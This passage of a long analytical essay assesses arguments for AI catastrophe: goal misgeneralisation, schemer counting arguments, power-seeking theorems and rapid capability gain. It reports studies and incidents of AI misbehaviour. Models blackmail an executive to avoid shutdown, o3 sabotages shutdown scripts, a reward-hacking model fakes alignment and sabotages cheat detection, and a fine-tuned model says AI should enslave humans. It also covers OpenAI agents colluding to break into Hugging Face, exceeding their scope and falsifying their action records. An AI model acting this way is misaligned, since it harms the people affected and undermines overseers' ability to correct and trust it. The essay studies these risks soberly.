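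Their running example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learned to follow a bot that knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, although it could see that it was losing points for each wrong sphere. An agent that stood still would have scored about zero, so this agent's navigation skill made the result worse. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was plain incompetence.

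The same thing happened in a language model. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of arithmetic dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknown letters and then gave the answer. When they asked it for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" because it had learned to always ask a question first.

Another of their examples is more relevant to warnings about powerful AI. An agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it became skilful, it felled every tree in most of its environments and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Where the researchers had set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back. The agent's own improvement created the new conditions, not someone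 moving a coin or swapping a bot, so keeping a system in a familiar environment would not necessarily prevent the fault.

### Counting the goals that fit

Two obvious goals fitted the CoinRun training. Far more may fit the training of a system that learns from much of what people write and do, and some defenders argue that this alone makes a wrong goal likely. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument. A superintelligent AI will have one of a vast number of possible goals, and humans would survive only a tiny fraction of them. Without a good reason to think that training favours that fraction, we should expect the AI to have a goal that humans would not survive.

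*Scheming AIs* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, develops a narrower version about schemers, systems that behave well in training because they expect this to bring them power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them, whereas a system that behaves well for any other reason needs a fairly specific goal, such as wanting exactly what the training rewards. So schemers outnumber other systems among the possible ones that do well in training.

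Carlsmith relies on a "hazy" counting argument, which holds that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He doubts the strict version, which concludes that training will probably produce a schemer, because training might favour one kind of system over another. He estimated the chance of a schemer at about 25% for a somewhat better than human system that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is trained by ordinary methods on long real-world tasks, and said the number came from his gut. He also described pressures against scheming. It takes extra reasoning, which may reduce a system's performance. And before a system understands that it is in training, training penalises a long-term goal whenever it reduces the system's short-term reward.

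Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where they used the same reasoning to reach a conclusion that everyone knows is false. Suppose that a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to get the examples right and answer the rest somehow is

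19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

Networks trained on sums learn to add, even though almost all the ways to fit their training examples give nonsense on new sums. If we went only by the number of such ways, we would expect a network to memorise its examples and fail at everything else, which is called overfitting. Researchers have deliberately built networks that score almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data, but gradient descent doesn't normally find them.

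Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give each the same probability. The probabilities then depend on how people divide the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a probability of 50%.

A small calculation shows how little the count settles. Say that 1,000 goals fit the training and only one is intended. If training is equally likely to produce each, the intended goal has a chance of 1 in 1,000. If training is 10,000 times likelier to produce the intended goal than any particular one of the others, the chance is

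10,000 / (10,000 + 999) ≈ 0.91

The number of goals is the same both times, so everything depends on what training favours.

This refutes the strict argument, but it doesn't establish the broader claim in the title of Belrose and Pope's essay. Their main evidence is that networks extend what they have learned to new cases. The CoinRun agent did that too, playing unfamiliar levels well as long as the coin was in the usual place. It had not overfitted, but it still had the wrong goal. Successful generalisation on tests that resemble the training therefore doesn't rule out a misgeneralised goal. Belrose and Pope also doubt scheming in particular, because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue that it could now escape. Experiments can test this argument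 about what training favours.

### The evolution analogy

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with natural selection. For millions of years, selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but people did not end up wanting descendants above all else. Instead, they wanted things that used to lead to descendants, such as sex and sweet, fatty food. With contraception and ice cream, they can now satisfy those appetites without having more descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI systems, and call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature system's preferences would match ours, however people train it.

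Langosco and colleagues use the analogy to make a more modest point, that a stand-in for the real goal is often simpler to learn and gives more frequent feedback. People eat several times a day, but it takes a lifetime to find out how many grandchildren they will have. This explains why a learning process might settle on the stand-in, but gives no reason to expect the stand-in to be strange or dangerous.

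Barnett and colleagues think the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent fails because selection can alter only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and none of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They compare selection to training a program that in turn trains a network, in which case it is unsurprising if the network's final behaviour is hard to predict. They think learning within one lifetime is a better comparison, because a person's experience also changes the connections that produce behaviour. If a child grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, you can predict with confidence that she will think so too.

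They are right that gradient descent differs from evolution, and the difference weakens any inference from evolution to AI systems with bizarre desires. But goals can still generalise wrongly. Gradient descent had direct control over every parameter of the CoinRun agent and still produced an agent that ran past the coin. Fine control helps only where two goals receive different training scores. The example of the child has the same gap, because she stays in the culture that raised her. Medieval merchants grew up under just such a ban and found ways to hide interest in the exchange rates of their bills. They had learned the rule, but in a form compatible with lending at a profit.

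The forum post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training a model for a particular task to selective breeding. This analogy is closer than natural selection, since a breeder, like a developer, chooses the traits and can stop when something goes wrong. But breeders still get results they did not choose. For example, people who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

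### Whether AI systems want anything

All these arguments refer to goals, and a common objection is that AI systems don't have any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls raising this objection with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in a recorded conversation that was never published. His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. By October 2026, Gowers had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, and he described his earlier arguments as ones that people think of when they first consider the subject and that already have well-known replies. But he wrote that he was far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view.

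One reply is that the mechanism does not require wants. Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour, and say explicitly that the system need not contain any representation of the goal or any desire for it. Langosco and colleagues went further and tried to measure goal-directedness. They took paths through a small grid and asked which explained each path better, an agent heading for some square or a device following a fixed policy. In symbols, a policy has a misgeneralised goal if its reward is low in the new conditions and, on average,

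p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

where τ is the path, p_agt is the probability of that path under the agent explanation and p_dev is its probability under the device explanation. The path of a system that went reliably to the wrong square got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. The path of a system that merely broke down got 0.07. The researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large and complex environments, so nobody can run it on a chatbot.

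Yudkowsky and Soares write that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary", since it beats you either way. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the question matters for prediction. I think this is the stronger part of the sceptics' case, even for someone who does not care about consciousness. Stockfish plays to win, but its goal-directed behaviour is limited to the game, and it has never tried to stop anyone closing the program. Warnings of catastrophe depend on systems having goals that extend well beyond the task at hand, and calling a system goal-directed does not show that it has such goals.

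In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry sees no reason to read a deployed model's deceptions as serving aims of its own, because nothing about the model's future depends on whether they succeed. He contrasts models with genes, which have something like interests because whether a gene spreads depends on what it does. But a system can pursue a goal left over from training without benefiting from it. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran right even though it gained nothing by doing so.

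### Wrong goals in language models

Game-playing agents are small and simple, whereas the warnings concern systems more like today's language models. *Emergent Misalignment* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers trained it further on 6,000 short coding exchanges in which the assistant put security holes into the code without telling the user, then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

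The most important comparison is with a model trained on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a computer security class. That model did not turn hostile. The original examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "harm the person you are talking to", and the model trained on them learned something like the broader of the two. The original model's hostility is not quite a misgeneralised goal in Shah and colleagues' sense, because the training itself rewarded bad behaviour. But it shows that a large model can learn a far broader lesson from narrow training than anyone put into the examples.

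In November 2025 Anthropic's researchers found a similar effect with less contrived training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic really uses, choosing ones that allowed the cheats. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. When asked about its goals, it produced reasoning about faking good behaviour in about half of its responses. When given the code of a project meant to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted on its own. As in CoinRun, the training was consistent with more than one goal, in this case both "behave well" and "behave well in chat".

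When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The other misbehaviour seems to have come from the model associating cheating with being the kind of system that does bad things.

Developers still have trouble with this problem in their newest models. *Will AI Kill You?*, by Singal, notes that OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such a model may have learned "finish the task" where its developers intended "finish the task within these limits". Alternatively, the reward may have been badly specified, so that it encouraged finishing tasks without penalising the model for exceeding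 its limits. An outsider can't tell which happened. The episode supports the sceptics in one respect, since the company caught the fault before release.

A study from August 2026 reported that automated researchers, AI systems that devise and run experiments, had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If that holds up, known faults may be getting easier to fix, which would help the sceptics' case. But researchers can only target a fault after somebody notices it, and mitigation makes it rarer or milder without necessarily eliminating it. Using random coins in 2% of levels was limited in the same way.

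### Are the faults human or alien?

Barnett and colleagues object that the bad behaviour seen in AI so far is human in kind, as they argued about blackmail and antisemitism. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they favour enhancing human intelligence, and Barnett and colleagues therefore conclude that if very intelligent humans would be acceptable, very intelligent AI systems that are morally similar to humans should be too. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that models behave strangely when given exotic inputs designed to break them. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to operate mostly on such inputs.

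The emergent misalignment results mostly support the objection. A model that talks about enslaving people probably learned from human writing to sound like a film villain. Some of the other faults are harder to find in people. For example, no human adult asks what 6 is. In the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Singal, one agent used a file name to tell another to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Soldiers also sacrifice themselves, but hardly anyone would do so to find out how a test is marked.

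An AI system with human faults could still be dangerous, since people with ordinary human minds have seized power and kept it. Whether its faults are human matters more for the kind of catastrophe than for whether one could happen. A tyrant wants subjects, so a system with human vices and superhuman ability might take permanent control of humanity's future without killing everyone. Extinction as a side effect is easier to explain if a system does not care about people at all, and there is little evidence of such indifference in language models.

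### How much is established

In simple games, researchers have observed the whole process in a single system. Its training fit two goals equally well, and its behaviour in new conditions showed that it had learned the wrong one. That is slightly more than level 3 requires. Level 4 cannot be met, because nobody can calculate in advance which goal a given training run will produce, or how often. For large language models, the evidence is at level 3. Separate experiments have shown that training can fit several patterns, that models can learn the broader one, and that good behaviour can fail in new settings.

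The catastrophe arguments also require a wrong goal to become a stable, long-range goal that opposes people, and that link is still at level 2. The CoinRun agent's goal lasted only until the end of the level and did not conflict with anyone's interests. Betley's model gave hostile answers one time in five and friendly ones in many other cases, and OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred good examples could undo this kind of damage. Experiments on blackmail and resistance to shutdown tested models in situations that researchers had constructed, usually for a single session.

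Carlsmith himself gives a reason to doubt that a goal would stay fixed. He imagines a person who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for a favourite charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him stack better. By the end he might care mainly about bricks. Gradient descent likewise keeps adjusting a system that has begun to hide its goal, and no experiment has yet shown a long-range goal surviving that.

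## Incentives to seek power

A misgeneralised goal may do little harm by itself. The CoinRun agent, for example, harmed nobody when it ran past the coin. Defenders of the catastrophe arguments expect more harm from more capable systems, because they think such systems would seek power as a means to whatever goal they had.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. He imagined a robot whose only purpose was to play chess. Unless its makers took special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, because a robot that is off can't win, and it would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in 2012. He argued that some intermediate aims help achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims included surviving,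 keeping their goals unchanged, thinking better, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence, because agents with different ends converge on the same means. It supports one of the premises in Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI.

### Useful, noticed and acted on

Bostrom moved in one sentence from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. That step involves at least three claims, which need different evidence.

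- Power is useful for most goals. This is a claim about how the world works, and it would be true or false even if nobody ever built an AI system.
- A capable planner would notice that power is useful. A system that works out how to reach a goal would find plans that involve getting more money, more access or protection from shutdown.
- A trained system would act on such plans at people's expense. It would carry them out even when they harm people or when its operators have forbidden them.

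Hardly anyone disputes that power is often useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him, but that he isn't trying to become one because he would rather have the time it would take.

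Thorstad adds that the amount of power matters. Wanting some power, such as a monthly salary, is normal and compatible with being harmless, but few people rob banks and almost nobody wants permanent control over humanity. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that many intelligent agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower people if they succeeded.

The length of the task also matters. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay the milk. An agent whose goal was to keep your fridge stocked for fifty years would have more reason to secure a supply and to stop people from switching it off. The argument is therefore strongest for systems with long-term goals.

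### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the claim that power is useful. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state, and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

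They defined the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and D is a probability distribution over reward functions R. V*_R(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

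A small case shows how the result comes about. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is a single end state, or carry on to a junction where it chooses one of three end states, A, B and C. It stays in its end state for good, and only the rewards of the end states count. If the four rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so

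P(carrying on is optimal) = P(max(r_A, r_B, r_C) > r_off) = 3/4

If the distribution spreads rewards evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state's power is the average of one draw, 1/2, and the junction's power is the average of the best of three draws, 3/4. With 999 end states beyond the junction instead of three, carrying on would be optimal 999 times in 1,000.

The result doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. An agent that gets 10 for shutting down and 3, 2 and 1 for the other three end states does best by shutting down. But there are 24 ways to assign those four rewards to the four states, and only 6 of them give the 10 to shutdown. In the other 18, the agent does best by carrying on.

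Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose that the futures open after action a include a relabelled copy of the futures open after action a′, and that the agent can't reach either set of futures by some other action. Then, for every discount rate γ,

P(s, a, γ) ≥_most P(s, a′, γ)

where P(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is optimal in state s. The sign "≥_most" means that, whatever rewards you start with, at least as many reshufflings of them favour a as favour a′. They also showed that agents seeking the highest long-run average reward tend to avoid any single end state. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, and staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions would therefore make it best to stay alive, even if they have nothing to do with Pac-Man's actual score.

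In worlds this simple, the claim that power is useful reaches level 4, since anyone can calculate how often keeping options open is the best choice. But the theorem is about optimal policies under reshuffled rewards, and real AI systems have neither. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal, and that developers try to choose good rewards. Suppose the designers of the four-state agent add 1 to the reward for shutting down. If the original rewards lie between 0 and 1, shutting down is now always best, and the chance that the agent carries on falls from 75% to zero. The theorem remains true because three out of four reshufflings would give the bonus to another state, but the designers chose to give it to shutting down.

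They also did not show that an agent with more power, as they define it, takes it from someone else. They conjectured that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but said they did not yet understand if, when or why this happens.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later relaxed the assumption that agents are optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which also covers agents that learn from experience. They found that power-seeking tendencies arise whenever a decision-making process is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can point it at one outcome as easily as at another. Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, partly because training with rewards does not necessarily produce a system that aims at reward.

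In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind examined how training affects the result. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training and then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent would probably avoid shutdown. The proof connects the theorem to goal misgeneralisation, but it treats the learned goal as a random draw from the goals consistent with training. As with the counting argument for schemers, the conclusion depends on whether training resembles such a draw.

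### Objections from philosophers

Thorstad shows that the theorem is sensitive to how people divide up outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If the four-state agent had 97 sheep-counting end states instead of one shutdown state, then by the same arithmetic it would go to Dreamland 97 times in 100.

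Thorstad thinks this is a problem for defenders either way. If Dreamland would work, resistance to shutdown is easy to fix and not much of a threat. If it wouldn't work because a clever agent would realise that all the sheep-counting states amount to being off, then we can infer little about what the agent would do from the number of states.

A defender can accept that counting states is the wrong approach. They can reply that most goals people would give an AI system involve changing something outside it, which a system can't do if it is off or only counting internally. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about which goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was meant to hold without such a claim.

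Thorstad also denies that the reshuffled values show what an agent might easily have been like. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more reshufflings that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same is true of a superintelligence that has learned a great deal about morality from human data. As a small test, he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and explained why.

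GPT-4o's answer shows that it can predict what people would think of the plan, but the answer doesn't show what a system would do midway through a long task when nobody has asked about the ethics. Experiments on that have had less reassuring results.

Gallow concedes more to the defenders. He supposes that a superintelligence he calls Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would be more likely than chance to make. He finds that she would be biased towards choices that leave less to luck, keep her present desires, and allow more choices later. But he finds no better than even odds that she would promote her own survival, enhance her mind or acquire resources. Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks, so it would be more willing to seek it. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want,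 so anyone who says the drawbacks are few has already assumed something about Sia's desires.

Some philosophers dispute even that agents are biased towards keeping their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that dropping a goal is not a failure to take the means to it, because an agent that no longer has the goal has no reason to take those means. This seems right about an agent that changes its own mind, but it is less reassuring when people retrain a system. Before the retraining starts, the system still has its current goal, and stopping them would be a means to it.

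*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the original claim. It defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, counting a particular probability of a result as an option. A living agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead, and it has other options as well. An agent with unknown goals is therefore more likely to choose survival than death. Money and computing power help an agent achieve almost any goal, and if a resource improved its chances of achieving every possible goal, practically any agent that cared about anything would choose to have it.

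Real choices usually involve a trade-off, and then ranking options by power can fail to predict what an agent will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out its least favourite outcome and leaves a 50% chance of each of the others. Another lets it raise the chance of its favourite outcome to 60% and leaves 20% for each of the others. An agent that is content with two of the outcomes and hates the third gets a value of 1 from the first option and 0.8 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes gets 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second, so it prefers the second. An observer would therefore need to know the agent's goal to predict its choice. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can remove this need.

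The prediction that agents will seek power is strongest for those with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such a chance would tempt almost any agent, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require giving up a great deal. An agent surrounded by strong rivals might prefer not to compete for power. If Tarsney is right, the temptation is weakest in the systems that people can safely test, so the most worrying form of the prediction is hard to test in advance.

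He also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Even then, the competition may not lead to extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people in other countries. Permanent loss of human control may therefore require a much weaker desire for power than extinction does.

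### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

These arguments concern what an agent with some goal would have reason to do. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether trained language models behave that way.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which 16 models from several companies controlled an email account at an invented firm. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Many of the models wrote out their reasoning, including that blackmail was wrong, before sending the message. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him in 37% of runs when instructed not to jeopardise human safety or use personal information as leverage.

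A trained model can infer that blocking a shutdown would protect its goal, and act on this at someone's expense. But the researchers who showed this built their scenario to leave the model few other options, and Anthropic said it had seen nothing like this in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

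In one variation of the experiment, some models resorted to blackmail even when the researchers told them that their replacement would have the same goal. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this well. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would have no reason to object to a replacement that played better chess. The models may have valued their own survival for its own sake, or they may have been completing a familiar kind of story in which a threatened machine fights back. Both possibilities are worrying, but they are different from the mechanism that instrumental convergence describes.

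In 2025 the research group Palisade tested shutdown more directly by giving models a series of simple maths problems and warning them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In an early test, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused, because their instructions told them both to finish the maths problems and to let the computer shut down. When they added a sentence saying that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, the models they examined stopped sabotaging it. This suggests that the models had resisted shutdown because they were following the instruction to finish the problems, not because they valued staying on.

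Palisade also tested clearer instructions and reported that most models then sabotaged the shutdown less, but that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sometimes did it. In a fuller study that September, some models interfered in up to 97% of runs under certain wordings. Models resisted more when the wording suggested that their survival was at stake. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour, but apparently not all of it.

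The DeepMind result is less reassuring about the mechanism than about the models. In the theory, a system resists shutdown because it can't finish its task if it is off, which doesn't require a desire to survive, and o3 behaved that way. The result does show that one clear sentence was enough to prevent this, at least in those models.

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published a broader criticism, *Lessons from a Chimp*. In it, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, described what the apes did in human terms and had no strong theory to test. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, was forming sentences, but after studying the videotapes in detail he concluded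 that Nim was largely imitating his teachers and responding to their prompts. Summerfield and colleagues think that some AI researchers similarly read intentions into behaviour that their own instructions produced, and often lack proper control conditions.

The criticism fits the early shutdown tests well, since changing the prompt changed the result. It fits the blackmail study less well, because the models almost never resorted to blackmail in versions with neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. The recipient of a blackmail message is also in the same position whether the sender intended to blackmail him or was imitating someone who did.

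### The attack on Hugging Face

All of those scenarios were invented. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also happened during a test, but nobody had designed the test to tempt them into it, and they broke into a real company's systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account by outsiders. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much for three people to analyse, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment.

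OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, which asks them to find ways into software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents assigned to them began to look for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, and within a few hours more than 50 of them had joined in. One agent acted as an organiser and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents exchanging messages were taking part in the attack, and METR estimates that about 60% of their messages and files concerned it.

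The agents were trying to get passing scores. They thought the test's scorer would check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way, but METR understands that OpenAI never put such a check in place. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data, but METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about the scorer. Some agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Some tried to falsify records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

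Thorstad treats GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours as evidence that a model knows right from wrong. These agents could also tell that they were breaking the rules, and they carried on anyway, which weakens Thorstad's inference from a model's good answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", that they were working under reduced safeguards, and that an unreleased internal model was mainly responsible. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

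One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of that post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that.

The reader's explanation is probably right, but it does not count against the argument from power-seeking. Omohundro's robot doesn't seek power for its own sake either. It takes computers because they help it win at chess. In July the agents recruited one another, gained access that nobody had given them and tried to conceal what they had done, all to pass a test. They pursued resources, options and freedom from interference for that narrow goal, to another company's detriment. This is the best evidence so far that a trained system will seek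 power because it is useful, and it puts that link at level 3.

It is much weaker evidence that AI systems would seek power on a scale that threatens human control. The agents on ExploitGym needed only a passing score. They wanted access because it would help with that one test, and had no evident use for it afterwards. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain as self-preservation. It makes sense if survival is only a means, because an agent has less reason to protect itself when others will continue its work. The claim that a system would gather general-purpose power, keep it after the task is over and use it to prevent people from ever correcting it remains at level 2.

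## Rapid capability gain

People usually make a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and changing the design. The engineers who built the Comet, the first jet airliner, did not know that repeated flights would crack its cabin around the openings. Investigators worked this out after two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, and later airliners had stronger cabins. Anyone who warns of AI catastrophe has to explain why people could not deal with wrong goals and power-seeking the same way.

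The usual explanation is rapid capability gain. If AI systems improve enormously within weeks or months, they may go from too weak to do much harm to too strong to correct before people can find out what is wrong with them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down for this reason. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes him asking them to pace new capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

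### From Good's machine to AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

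His argument gives a reason to expect continued improvement, but not large improvement. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with 110, which designs one with 115, and each step adds half as much as the step before. The improvement never stops, but no machine reaches 120.

Good also started with a machine that outperforms everyone at every intellectual task. People now ask about an earlier stage, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. A system could do that research well and be poor at much else, so the feedback could begin before anyone builds Good's machine.

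### A simple model

Suppose that AI systems do all the research that improves AI software. Let A be the software level, meaning how much a fixed set of chips can accomplish, so that A doubles when researchers find a way to get the same results from half the computing. The simplest model is

growth rate of A = c × A^(r − 1)

The growth rate is the proportional increase per month, c sets the starting pace, and r is the return to research effort. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, which speeds up progress, but it also means that they have already found the easier improvements, which slows it down. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and A doubles at regular intervals.

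Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r = 1.2, that factor is 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If r = 0.8, it is 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, so each takes about 15% more time. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient, and the time they take depends on r and on the length of the first doubling.

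| r | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.8 years | 5.8 months |
| 1.0 | 10 years | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 20 years | 20 months |

Debates about an intelligence explosion often focus on whether r is above 1, but the starting pace can matter more. If capability first doubles in a month, it can reach a thousandfold gain long before a process whose first doubling takes a year, even if the first process is slowing and the second is accelerating. The first doubling could be short because a company that automated its research might go from a few thousand researchers to the equivalent of far more.

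The model can't be right indefinitely. If r stays at 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, it predicts infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, which is impossible. Software efficiency will eventually approach a limit, and the model does not predict where that limit is.

A also doesn't measure danger. By outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much computing to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-3. If better software is worth as much as extra computing, a thousandfold gain equals between one and two increases of that size. That might be enough to turn a system that people can control into one they can't, but the model doesn't show that it would be.

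### What could hold r down

The difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI researchers' ability to find them. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad uses such evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He also argues that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do, for example in chess and weather forecasting, and that a single slow step can hold up a whole research process.

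The chip industry kept up the doublings by hiring more researchers, so its figures don't rule out an explosion. In the model, better software supplies the extra researchers automatically, and r determines whether it supplies them fast enough for an explosion. Thorstad's evidence is therefore relevant to the size of r but doesn't settle it.

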